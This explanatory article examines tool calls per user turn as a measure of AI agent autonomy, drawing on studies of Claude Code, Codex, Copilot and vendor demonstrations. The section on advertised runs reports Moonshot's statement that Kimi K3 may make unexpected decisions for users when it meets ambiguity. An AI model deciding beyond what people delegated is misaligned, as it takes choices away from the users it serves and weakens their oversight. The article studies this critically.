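# Tool calls per user turn as a measure of AI agent autonomy

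## Tool calls, steps and user turns

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. The model itself can only take in and produce text, so it relies on tools to open files, search a codebase, run commands or fetch web pages. Many agents write software. Much of the evidence on how people work with agents day to day comes from two of these coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, because both log every session by default.

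Such an agent may make one tool call or a hundred before it reports back to the person who gave it the task. The log records every call and message, so the average number of calls per message is easy to calculate. Companies and researchers use that number as a sign of how independently agents work. Interpreting it requires care because the field uses the word "turn" for two different things.

### The agent loop

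*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, describes the loop at the core of these products. A person writes a message. The *harness*, which is the software around the model, combines the message with instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends them to the model. The model's response may contain one or more *tool calls*. A tool call is a structured request to run a tool, written as a short piece of text, often in the data format JSON, that gives the tool's name and its arguments. The harness, not the model, runs the calls. It then adds the results to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model, which responds again. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call, and the person reads that response.

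*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one pass through this loop in Codex. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model's first response includes its reasoning and a call to the shell tool with a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command and appends the reasoning, the call and the call's output to the prompt, giving the output the same identifier as the call. It then queries the model again with the extended prompt. Each query includes the whole history, so the prompt grows with every call.

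A fuller example comes from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a manual page for developers who build on the loop inside Claude Code. The person writes one message, asking the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called `auth.ts`. The model then responds four times:

| Response | What the model requests | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests (three fail) | 1 |
| 2 | Read `auth.ts` and its test file | 2 |
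| 3 | Edit `auth.ts`, then run the tests again (all pass) | 2 |
| 4 | Nothing; it reports the fix in plain text | 0 |

Each row is a *step*, one model response together with the results of its tool calls. The whole table is one *user turn*, a human message and everything the agent does until the next human message. This user turn has four steps and five tool calls. The two counts differ because a single response can hold several calls, as the second and third responses do here.

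The closing response need not announce finished work. It may be a question to the user, as Bolin points out, and the loop ends all the same. A user turn can also stop early because the person interrupts, or because the agent hits a limit on steps or spending that the developer has set. (Anthropic's loop has no such limit unless someone sets one.)

A harness may ask the person to approve a command before it runs, and Robbes and colleagues describe settings that range from approving each action to accepting everything automatically. An approval does not begin a new user turn. The developer-site version of OpenAI's *Running agents* tells programmers to treat approvals as pauses in a run so that their counts stay consistent. A log with one message and thirty calls can therefore come from a person who approved each call or from one who was away while the agent worked.

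An agent can also start a second agent through a tool call. This *subagent* works in a fresh conversation and makes its own calls. In Anthropic's design, only its final response goes back to the first agent, as the result of that one call, so the main conversation may show a single call even if the subagent made forty. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share, the agent delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. Whether to include a subagent's calls is one of several disputed counting rules. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a paper on agents that optimise code for graphics chips, counts them separately.

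### Two meanings of "turn"

Most people would call the `auth.ts` example one turn, since the person spoke once and the agent answered once. Anthropic's manual counts four turns because it defines a turn as "one round trip inside the loop", which is a step. However, the manual's setting for a maximum number of turns counts only round trips with tool calls, so the example uses three. A limit of two would stop the agent before it edited the file.

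In studies of how people use agents, "turn" mostly means the user turn. Baumann and colleagues define a turn as running from the user's prompt to the agent's response. Anthropic's researchers define it similarly, although the company's manual uses the word differently. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) times a turn from when Claude starts working to when it stops. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds about four turns in a typical session, each consisting of a prompt and the actions that follow it. Bolin also uses "turn" for everything from user input to agent response, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn.

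Sometimes both meanings of "turn" appear on the same page. *Running agents*, in the manual for OpenAI's Python toolkit, describes a turn limit that counts passes through the inner loop. Further down, it describes an entire run, however many passes it takes, as "a single logical turn in a chat conversation". A sentence in Anthropic's manual says that a waiting message starts a new turn and that the count of turns then starts over for that turn. This makes sense only if the sentence uses "turn" in both senses.

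The type of document also doesn't reliably show which kind of turn is meant. *Codified Context* (2026), a usage study of 283 sessions over 70 days, reports 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 "autonomous agent turns", or about six per prompt. Those agent turns are part of the inner loop, so they are not user turns.

The difference between steps and user turns is large enough to invalidate a comparison. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of agent behaviour from logs of real use, reports that its Claude Code sessions averaged 52.4 tool calls, 23.7 "agent turns" and 5.8 messages written by users, plus 2.0 that the harness generated under the user's name. An agent turn here must be a step, because there are far more agent turns than user messages. The sessions therefore averaged 2.2 tool calls per agent turn and 9.0 per user-written message, and either figure could appear in a chart as "tool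 calls per turn".

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by dividing sessions into requests and requests into steps, instead of using "turn" as a unit. A request corresponds to a user turn.

### Mean, median and longest run

Suppose a session has *n* user turns, and the agent makes $c_1$ tool calls in the first, $c_2$ in the second, and so on. Two measures follow directly:

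$$\text{calls per user turn} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n}$$

$$\text{longest run} = \max(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n)$$

The first is the mean number of tool calls per human message. The second is the largest number of consecutive tool calls with no human message between them.

A session might have three user turns, with 2, 4 and 30 tool calls. The total is 36, so the mean is 12 calls per turn. The median, which is the middle value when the turns are ordered by size, is 4, and the longest run is 30. All three figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of the session. The mean is arguably the oddest, since no turn had close to 12 calls.

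If the last task had taken 60 calls, the mean would rise to 22 and the longest run to 60, but the median would stay at 4. If the person had instead sent a fourth message to say thanks, and the agent had replied without calling a tool, the mean would fall from 12 to 9 and the median from 4 to 3, even though the agent had handled the three tasks in the same way.

This matters because the number of calls varies widely between user turns. Zhu and colleagues collected about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers, containing about 430,000 tool calls. The mean was 10.8 calls per request and the median was 2. At least 25% of requests involved no tool calls, while 10% involved 30 or more and 1% involved 113 or more. The distribution is skewed, with many small values and a long tail of large ones that pulls the mean far above the median.

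Half of the requests involved two calls or fewer, so together they contribute at most one call to the overall mean of 10.8 and make up less than a tenth of all calls. The median therefore describes the ordinary request, but most of the agent's activity is in the other requests. The mean reflects that activity, but most of its size comes from a minority of long runs. It would be wrong to conclude from these data that a typical request sets off eleven tool calls, or that agents mostly work in bursts of two.

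The choice matters even more for trends. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* looked at the duration of user turns, which has the same kind of tail. The median was around 45 seconds and moved only slightly over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one user turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic regards the tail as more revealing because it contains the most ambitious uses and because an influx of inexperienced users can keep the median steady. That seems a fair reason to look at the tail, but the result then describes only a very small share of use.

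The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* values, and very large values affect it less than they affect the ordinary mean. For 2, 4 and 30 it is about 6.2, between the median of 4 and the mean of 12. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* plots geometric means alongside medians. A single user turn with no tool calls makes the geometric mean zero, so anyone using it on data like those of Zhu and colleagues has to leave such turns out or adjust for them.

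The longest run uses only one user turn from each session. It also tends to be higher in sessions with more user turns, just as the highest of ten dice rolls tends to be higher than the highest of two. A change in how long people keep a session open can therefore change the longest run even if the agent stays the same. In a session with a single human message, the longest run, the mean and the median are equal, and at least half of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected had only one request.

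Calls per user turn can be averaged across sessions in two ways. If one session has a single message and 30 calls, and another has nine messages and 18 calls, pooling them gives 48 calls to 10 messages, or 4.8 calls per user turn. Calculating the figure for each session first gives 30 and 2, which average 16. Pooling gives every message equal weight, while the second method gives every session equal weight. The longest run is usually measured by finding the maximum in each session and averaging the maxima. Anthropic did this in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), where the average for its own staff reached 21.2 calls. That figure isn't comparable with the 10.8 of Zhu and colleagues, which is an average of all runs, not just the longest in each session.

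### What the count might show

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent operates "independently of human direction and oversight". Autonomy in this sense is a property of a deployment and depends on the model's behaviour, the user's supervision and the product's design. The same model can therefore be more autonomous with one user than with another.

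The earlier example of a user turn with 30 calls could involve very different degrees of autonomy. The person may have written one vague sentence and left the agent to work out what the problem was, which approach to take and when to stop. Or the person may have listed 30 files and the exact change to make in each, leaving the agent almost nothing to decide. The count is just as ambiguous about the amount of work. Thirty calls might build a feature that would take a programmer all day, or they might make a small repair because the agent reads files a few lines at a time and keeps running the wrong command. It is therefore unclear what the count shows about an agent's autonomy or the amount of work it has done, and what else someone would need to know to interpret it.

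## The view that longer runs of calls show more delegation

One view is that a longer run of calls means a person has delegated more of the work to the agent. An agent that makes 30 calls in a row with no human message has taken 30 actions without new direction. Anthropic interprets its own usage data this way, and several companies now advertise how many calls their models can make in one run.

The objection that many long runs are wasteful doesn't refute this view, because a person can delegate a task and then discard the result. In SWE-chat, about 40% of the code that agents wrote never reached a commit. It would be a more serious problem for the view if runs got longer for reasons unrelated to what people delegate.

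### Each call as a chance to step in

The argument starts from the fact that a person can interrupt the agent or type a message between one model response and the next. Zhu and colleagues note that the harness delivers such a message with the next tool result rather than holding it until the run ends. This chance to intervene comes once per step, not once per call, but the two counts are close because the sessions in their study averaged only 1.2 calls per step.

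Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns. Calls that submit a finished plan made up 0.1% of all tool calls but were the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Someone who stops the agent at the plan is evidently watching, so their silence during the next 30 calls is some evidence that they are content to let it continue. Silence is weaker evidence if the person has stepped away, although leaving an agent to run unattended is also a way of delegating.

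Counting calls also avoids the errors that come from judging what a session was like. Baumann and colleagues labelled users by how they worked, including "vague requesters" who leave decisions to the agent. Two human annotators agreed on the label in 71 of 90 sessions, and the language model that labelled the full dataset matched the human labels in 69% of test cases. Counting calls doesn't require access to anything private either. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, counted 774.7 million tool calls in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, without collecting any prompts, model outputs or source code.

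Counting the calls in a run requires access to the whole session. Anthropic has this access for Claude Code, its own product. On its public API, which other companies' agents use, it sees individual tool calls but can't reconstruct the runs they belong to.

Elapsed time is just as easy to log, but it depends heavily on how fast the model generates text. In Copilot sessions with more than one user turn, text generation took a median of 13.7% of the session and tools took 2.0%, while the user's pauses took up most of the rest. If an agent makes 20 calls and spends ten seconds generating text before each one, a model twice as fast would cut the generation time from 200 seconds to 100. Autonomy measured by run time would fall, even though the person had delegated the same task and the agent had still made 20 calls.

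Slow tools distort elapsed time in the other direction, by lengthening it. Zhu and colleagues found that calls lasting more than a minute were 4% of all calls but accounted for 85% of the time spent on tools. One long test run can therefore add more to the duration than dozens of file reads. The call count has an advantage over elapsed time for comparing models released a year apart.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

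The most direct evidence for the view comes from *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). The company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year, using an automated tool designed to protect privacy.

| Measure | February 2025 | August 2025 |
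|---|---|---|
| Longest run of tool calls, averaged over transcripts | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task complexity, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Transcripts that implement new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Transcripts that design or plan code | 1.0% | 9.9% |

On the complexity scale, 1 stands for basic edits and 5 for work that would take a human expert weeks or months. Anthropic gives troubleshooting Python import errors as an example of a task near 3.2, and implementing and optimising a caching system as one near 3.8. Anthropic concluded that people were giving Claude harder work and more autonomy.

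The 21.2 figure is an average of only the longest run of calls in each transcript, so the typical number of calls per user turn must have been lower. Anthropic blurs this difference in its own summary, where it states that Claude Code "generally handles around 20" actions before it needs human input.

The results are more persuasive together than separately. The longest run tends to be longer in sessions with more user turns, so the fall in human turns should have shortened it, but it rose by 116%. Fewer human turns could also lengthen runs by dividing the same calls among fewer of them. Even so, if the number of calls per transcript had stayed the same, the fall from 6.2 human turns to 4.1 would have raised the mean number of calls per turn by only about half. Comparing this with the 116% rise is rough, because a maximum and a mean need not grow at the same rate, but it suggests that agents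 were also making more calls per transcript.

The interviews support the idea that people chose to delegate more. Many employees described starting with simple tasks and handing over harder ones as their trust grew. One engineer compared this to their use of Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes and later for the daily commute.

In the survey, more than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, and they described checking Claude's output closely, especially when the stakes were high. Runs could still have grown longer if people now do more of their checking at the end. A long run is therefore evidence about what happened during the run, but it doesn't show that anyone accepted the result without checking it.

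### The change in tasks

Anthropic's staff used Claude Code for a different mix of work in the two months. The share of transcripts that involved building new features rose from about one in seven to more than one in three. If building a feature always takes longer runs than fixing a bug, the average run length would have risen even with no change in how closely people supervised each kind of task.

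A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could explain. Let *F* be the average longest run in transcripts that implement new features, and *O* the average in all other transcripts. If neither changed between February and August, then:

$$0.143F + 0.857O = 9.8$$

$$0.369F + 0.631O = 21.2$$

The solution is *F* ≈ 53 and *O* ≈ 2.6. Feature work would need runs about twenty times as long as all other work, including debugging and refactoring, for its growing share to explain the whole increase, which is hard to believe. In SWE-chat, turns averaged 6.3 minutes when prompts asked the agent to create, refactor or connect code, and 3.5 minutes when prompts were about understanding or testing code. That ratio is below two, far less than twenty, although the figures are in minutes rather than tool calls and come from different people.

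So the growth in feature work probably explains only part of the rise. But the calculation treats all features alike, and the higher complexity ratings suggest that the August features were bigger than the February ones.

Whether this counts against the view depends on what "delegation" means. A person who used to ask for a bug fix and now asks for a whole feature has delegated more, even if they supervise as closely as ever. That differs from giving the agent more freedom on the same task. Anthropic's heading for these results, which refers to harder problems and less oversight, covers both. Anthropic could separate them by comparing run lengths within one type of task at one level of complexity, but it did not publish that comparison. It would also help to know which decisions people left to the agent, which Anthropic studied in June 2026 using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

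Anthropic cautions that the mix of tasks may have changed partly because of how teams adopted Claude Code, not only because the model became more capable. It also notes that its sampling method can show changes in each task's share of the work but not in the total amount. It doubts that the findings apply elsewhere, because the staff were early adopters at the company that makes the tool. Its most capable models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have long since replaced. Claude Code's software also changed during 2025, and two months of data can't show whether runs lengthened gradually or jumped with a new release.

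### Counts from outside Anthropic

SWE-chat is a useful comparison because the developers in it don't work for one AI company. Its September 2026 version contains 1,996,558 tool calls and about 229,000 prompts, or roughly 8.7 calls per prompt. The sessions come from 589 people who installed a logging tool made by the company Entire and worked in 707 public code repositories. They used eight main agents, with Claude Code accounting for about 69% of sessions.

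The sample excludes private company code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. If a developer abandons everything the agent produced, the session never reaches the dataset, so failed attempts at delegation are probably underrepresented.

Baumann and colleagues also plot the distribution of tool calls across turns and conclude that one request often leads to several calls. Turns in the Claude Code sessions varied widely in duration. The median was about 20 seconds, but one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

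The rise in calls per prompt since an earlier version of the dataset is weak evidence that anyone began to delegate more, because the sample also changed. In April 2026, Baumann and colleagues had about 355,000 calls for 63,000 prompts, or 5.6 per prompt, and the ratio rose by about 55% over the next five months. During that time, the number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, Codex made roughly twice as many calls per user request as Claude Code. If every other product behaved like Codex, the shift away from Claude Code would raise the average by about 14%. That leaves most of the increase unexplained, but people working in the added repositories may have worked differently from the start.

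Liu and colleagues studied a much larger sample, 95.1 million GitHub Copilot user turns by 3.2 million people in the United States during the first week of June 2026. They report a mean of 7.6 calls per turn and a median of 4, with one turn in ten reaching 21 or more. Dividing total calls by total turns gives a slightly higher mean of 8.1. These figures are close to those from SWE-chat, which is reassuring because the two groups collected their data very differently.

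Liu and colleagues also report under the heading of autonomy that the agent, and not the user, initiated 87% of requests to the model. This is the length of the loop in another form. Each user turn begins with one request that the user initiates, so if a turn contains *k* requests on average, the agent's share is:

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

Copilot averaged about 8 requests per turn, which gives a share of 87.5%. Doubling that average to 16 would raise the share only to about 94%, so a percentage of this kind can make a large change in run length look small.

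The weekend figures are perhaps the best support for this view in the Copilot data. Sessions on Saturday and Sunday were fewer but longer, with more calls per turn. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers take on more ambitious tasks when nobody interrupts them. The models and software were presumably much the same as on weekdays, so the difference most likely came from the users and their tasks. We would expect this if the count tracks delegation, although the people who code at weekends may differ from those who code during the week.

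Tool failures also produced long runs in the same data. In about 9% of turns, tools failed and the agent kept retrying, and the median turn of this kind involved 36 requests to the model. A person who lets the agent retry has still left it alone, but if tools became less reliable, runs would get longer even if no one had decided to delegate more.

*Codified Context* covers a much smaller case, in which one developer, a chemist by background, built a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation with Claude Code. Its figure of about six per prompt counts agent turns rather than calls, so it can't be compared directly with the 8.7 from SWE-chat. The true ratio may be higher, because some early logs are missing and records of agents handing work to other agents cover only 31 of the 70 days.

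The project also shows that short messages can come with a lot of direction. More than 80% of the prompts were 100 words or shorter, but the agents could draw on about 26,000 lines of written conventions, specialist instructions and specifications. The agent had generated and updated many of these at the developer's direction. A count of messages would therefore miss much of the human guidance, because it was in place before a run began.

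### The runs that developers advertise

Model developers advertise long runs of tool calls. In November 2025 Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, announced that its K2 Thinking model could make 200 to 300 sequential tool calls "without human interference". The model had tools for web search, browsing and running code. In its tests, Moonshot limited the model to 120 steps on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and to 300 steps on search tasks, which is also the top of the advertised range.

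A benchmark also has no user who could interfere. The claim is about how long the model can keep working coherently, and it doesn't show how much work real users would hand over. Moonshot gave the same model fewer tools and fewer rounds of calls in its chat product to keep responses fast.

The numbers grew quickly in 2026. In April, Moonshot presented two long programming runs by Kimi K2.6. In one, the model sped up a small language model on a Mac from about 15 to 193 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. In the other, it reworked an open-source program for matching financial trades. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, advertised its MiMo-V2.5-Pro model in a similar way. For a university course, the model wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and the compiler passed all 233 of the course's hidden tests. The model also built a web application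 for editing video.

| Run | Tool calls | Hours | Calls per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, language model on a Mac | over 4,000 | over 12 | about 330 |
| Kimi K2.6, trade-matching program | over 1,000 | 13 | about 77 |
| Xiaomi, compiler | 672 | 4.3 | 156 |
| Xiaomi, video editor | 1,868 | 11.5 | 162 |

The two Kimi runs each lasted about half a day, but one contained roughly four times as many calls. Taken literally, the view implies that Moonshot delegated four times as much in that run, which seems unlikely since both were open-ended optimisation jobs. Moonshot names the harness it used for its benchmark scores but not the one it used for these runs, and it doesn't say how many human messages either run included.

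Calls per user turn can't be calculated without that missing number, the count of user turns. For the video editor, Xiaomi's release note refers to "a few simple instructions", while the product page, *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, describes the run as having "zero human intervention". The run had 1,868 calls per user turn if a person sent one instruction, but about 620 if they sent three.

Zhipu AI's demonstration of its GLM-5.1 model, which the company ran itself, shows how much the number of tool calls can depend on the limit on rounds. The model had to make a database answer as many search queries per second as possible. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy*, the best earlier result came from Claude Opus 4.6 in a standard test of 50 rounds, whereas Zhipu gave GLM-5.1 unlimited attempts. The run took 655 iterations and more than 6,000 tool calls, according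 to VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* The harness supplied a code skeleton and let the model edit, compile, test and profile its work. A run of 6,000 calls was possible only because Zhipu had removed the limit, so its length can't be compared with that of a run that had to stop after 50 rounds.

These demonstrations still have some bearing on delegation, because nobody can hand over a job that takes 4,000 calls to a model that loses track after 50. But the developers chose which runs to publicise, and none of the examples shows what customers ordinarily do.

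By July 2026, Moonshot was giving more prominence to how long its models ran. Its announcement of Kimi K3 features a single 48-hour run in which the model designed a chip. Moonshot still reports call counts, but by type. For an interactive history of the chip industry made in its Kimi Work product, it lists more than 2,800 web searches and page fetches and more than 1,100 data requests from the terminal.

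The same announcement lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations. Moonshot says that because it trained K3 heavily on long, difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when it meets a minor problem or an ambiguous request. It advises developers who need firm boundaries to write them into the model's instructions. This behavior is a direct problem for the view that longer runs show more delegation, because a run ends when the agent stops to ask a question but continues when the agent guesses, even if the user never meant to leave that decision to it.

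## The view that autonomy must be measured some other way

Anthropic interprets long runs of tool calls as a sign of delegation, but it used other measures to study autonomy directly. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* looks at how long agents worked, how people supervised them and how independent each action appeared to be. These measures follow from Anthropic's definition of autonomy, which ranges from doing exactly what a person has explicitly requested to choosing actions and methods with people barely involved.

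Autonomy in this sense depends on whether the model stops to ask questions or guesses the answers, whether the user watches every command or leaves it unattended, and whether the product asks for approval by default or lets everything through. The number of calls in a run reflects all three, so you can't tell from a rise in that number which of them changed, or whether the agent had any more freedom.

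### One agent at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues for this view with a thought experiment. A user asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, its tools, the computer it works on and the request stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
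|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summaries while the user does the research |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan that the user edits, then shares the work with the user |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the research and asks for the user's views along the way |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, except when it needs a password or a sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report; the user can only watch or shut it down |

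Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They conclude that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability.

A count of calls per user turn would capture much of this, since the level 5 agent never stops for a person and the level 2 agent stops often, but it could still miss the difference between neighbouring levels. Before writing the report, the level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it, while the level 3 agent may ask what the user wants the report to achieve. Each agent pauses once and gets one reply, so the two logs could look identical even though only the level 4 agent made the choice itself.

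The same essay describes a case where the definitions seem to conflict. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might run in the background and do a large number of sums without supervision. Feng and colleagues consider this agent highly autonomous because no user is involved. By Anthropic's definition the answer is less clear, because nobody oversees the agent but it also decides almost nothing. The agent would make a very high number of calls per user turn, so anyone who treats that number as a measure of autonomy has to accept that an agent can be autonomous without exercising any judgement.

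*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy as one of four properties of an agent, along with efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and its generality across tasks. The paper's autonomy scale is adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars. It runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight or control.

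The researchers suggest using the length of an agent's plans to approximate the complexity of its goals, and don't use it to measure autonomy. If they are right, a longer run may only mean that the goal took more steps. Their ratings of real systems show how autonomy and goal complexity can differ. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both receive A.3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo scores 2 for goal complexity and Claude scores 4. A Waymo self-driving car matches Claude on goal complexity but has a higher autonomy level, A.4. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, so they illustrate the distinction but don't prove that it holds in practice.

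Companies can already use such scales to decide how strictly to control an agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles for this purpose. It traces graduated scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea machines. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and metrics, groups current scales by whether they are based on the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role, none of which is a count of actions.

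### Duration and supervision in Claude Code

Anthropic's main measure for Claude Code is the duration of user turns. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled to over 45 minutes by January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic would have expected a jump at each launch if better models alone had caused it, so it suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product all contributed. The longest durations fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people back from holiday swapped hobby projects for narrower work tasks. If so, the measure fell because the mix of users and projects changed, and existing users may have supervised Claude just as before.

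Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports less smooth data from the software company Jellyfish's Claude Code records. With the model Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of run length stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. A new model can apparently cause a burst of very long runs without much lasting change.

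Duration doesn't show how closely users were supervising the agent, so Anthropic also looked at approvals and interruptions. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without manual approval (full auto-approval) in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%.

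Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

A call count would have missed this change in supervision, and might even have moved the other way. Suppose that a task always takes *C* calls and that a user who interrupts the agent then sends it back to the same task. If a share *p* of turns ends in an interruption, each task takes 1/(1 − *p*) turns on average, so:

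$$\text{calls per user turn} = C(1 - p)$$

When *p* rises from 0.05 to 0.09, calls per user turn fall by about 4%. The doubling of full auto-approval doesn't change this, because approving a command doesn't start a new user turn. The experienced users' agents would look slightly less autonomous by this measure, although the users had stopped approving individual actions in many more of their sessions.

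The number of tool calls per turn also depends on how often the agent stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. A model trained to ask such questions will have shorter runs than one trained to guess, even with the same user and task. Anthropic doesn't know whether Claude asks at the right moments, and notes that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often Claude asks.

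Among Anthropic's own staff, the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This appears to continue the fall in human turns that Anthropic reported for February to August, but the earlier study found 4.1 human turns per transcript in August, while the later one found 5.4 interventions per session that month. The two studies presumably used different samples or counted different things.

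Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It supports this with an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a human would need and its own is the time the model ran. Both figures could be true of a model that does five hours of human work in 40 minutes.

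### Scoring one call at a time

To study the agents that other companies build on its public API, Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. Claude read each call with its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and scored it from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it appears to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores.

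| Cluster of calls | Mean autonomy | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a system's health at regular intervals | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending automatic meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patient records for users who ask for them | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

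Sending a reminder can take a single call, yet reminders score well above bug fixes, which often involve reading files, editing them and running tests. Reminders seem to score higher because nobody asked for that particular reminder at that moment. An unprompted trade is a similar case. A short run therefore doesn't necessarily mean low autonomy. The health checks are even harder to measure by calls per user turn, because an agent that wakes on a timer may make calls all day without receiving a human message. With zero user turns, the ratio would be undefined.

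Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions, so it doesn't know how long the runs behind these calls were. The table therefore doesn't show that short runs are usually autonomous. To calculate calls per user turn, Anthropic would also have to know which messages came from a person directing the agent. That is hard to tell, because a human's message may be there only for the agent to moderate or analyse.

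The sampling method has its own effect on the results. Because Anthropic sampled calls and not sessions or customers, an agent that makes many calls has more chances to appear. If nine agents make 2 calls each and a tenth makes 82, the tenth agent accounts for 82% of the calls but only 10% of the agents. The same thing happens with user turns. If turn *i* contains $c_i$ calls, then the average length of the turn around a randomly chosen call is:

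$$\frac{c_1^2 + c_2^2 + \dots + c_n^2}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}$$

If three turns have 2, 4 and 30 calls, the mean is 12 calls per turn, but averaging over calls instead of turns gives 920/36, or about 25.6. A study that samples calls therefore mostly describes long runs. Anthropic found that software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in its sample, but software engineering's share of deployments could be much smaller, since coding agents edit files repeatedly.

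The same caution applies to the finding that 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop. Human involvement was more common for the simplest tasks (87% of calls) than for highly complex ones (67%). If complex tasks also take more calls, they are overrepresented in the sample, and the share of tasks with a person involved would be higher than 73%. But Anthropic's manual check found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none, which would make 73% too high. Anthropic doesn't give enough information to tell which error is larger.

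The gap between 87% and 67% is also some evidence for the rival view. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, longer runs tend to be less supervised, and the count would capture part of what Anthropic is trying to measure.

### Counting what people have to do

Another option is to measure human involvement instead of counting the agent's actions. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find the least involvement an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches the target, it belongs at level 5. If it doesn't, a person or another AI system approves or rejects its actions in a second round, offers advice in a third, and so on until the agent reaches the target.

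This test may not separate autonomy from capability as well as its designers want. An agent could fail the first round because the tasks are too hard for it or because its developers built it to wait for advice, and its level wouldn't distinguish the two reasons. The test is also expensive to run, since an agent must go through five rounds to be placed at level 1.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the same idea to define two measures for agents that must follow security rules. One is the total number of human interventions on tasks that the agent completes. The other, TCR@*k*, is the proportion of tasks it completes with no more than *k* interventions each. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It completes six alone, two with one intervention each and one with four, and it fails the last. The total is six interventions, TCR@0 is 60%, TCR@1 is 80% and TCR@4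 is 90%. The number of tool calls the agent makes per task doesn't affect either measure.

An intervention here means an action that the system can't confirm is within the rules, on the assumption that a person would then approve it. Stricter rules would therefore make the same model score as less autonomous. That would be a flaw in a measure of the model alone, but it makes sense if autonomy is a property of the whole deployment.

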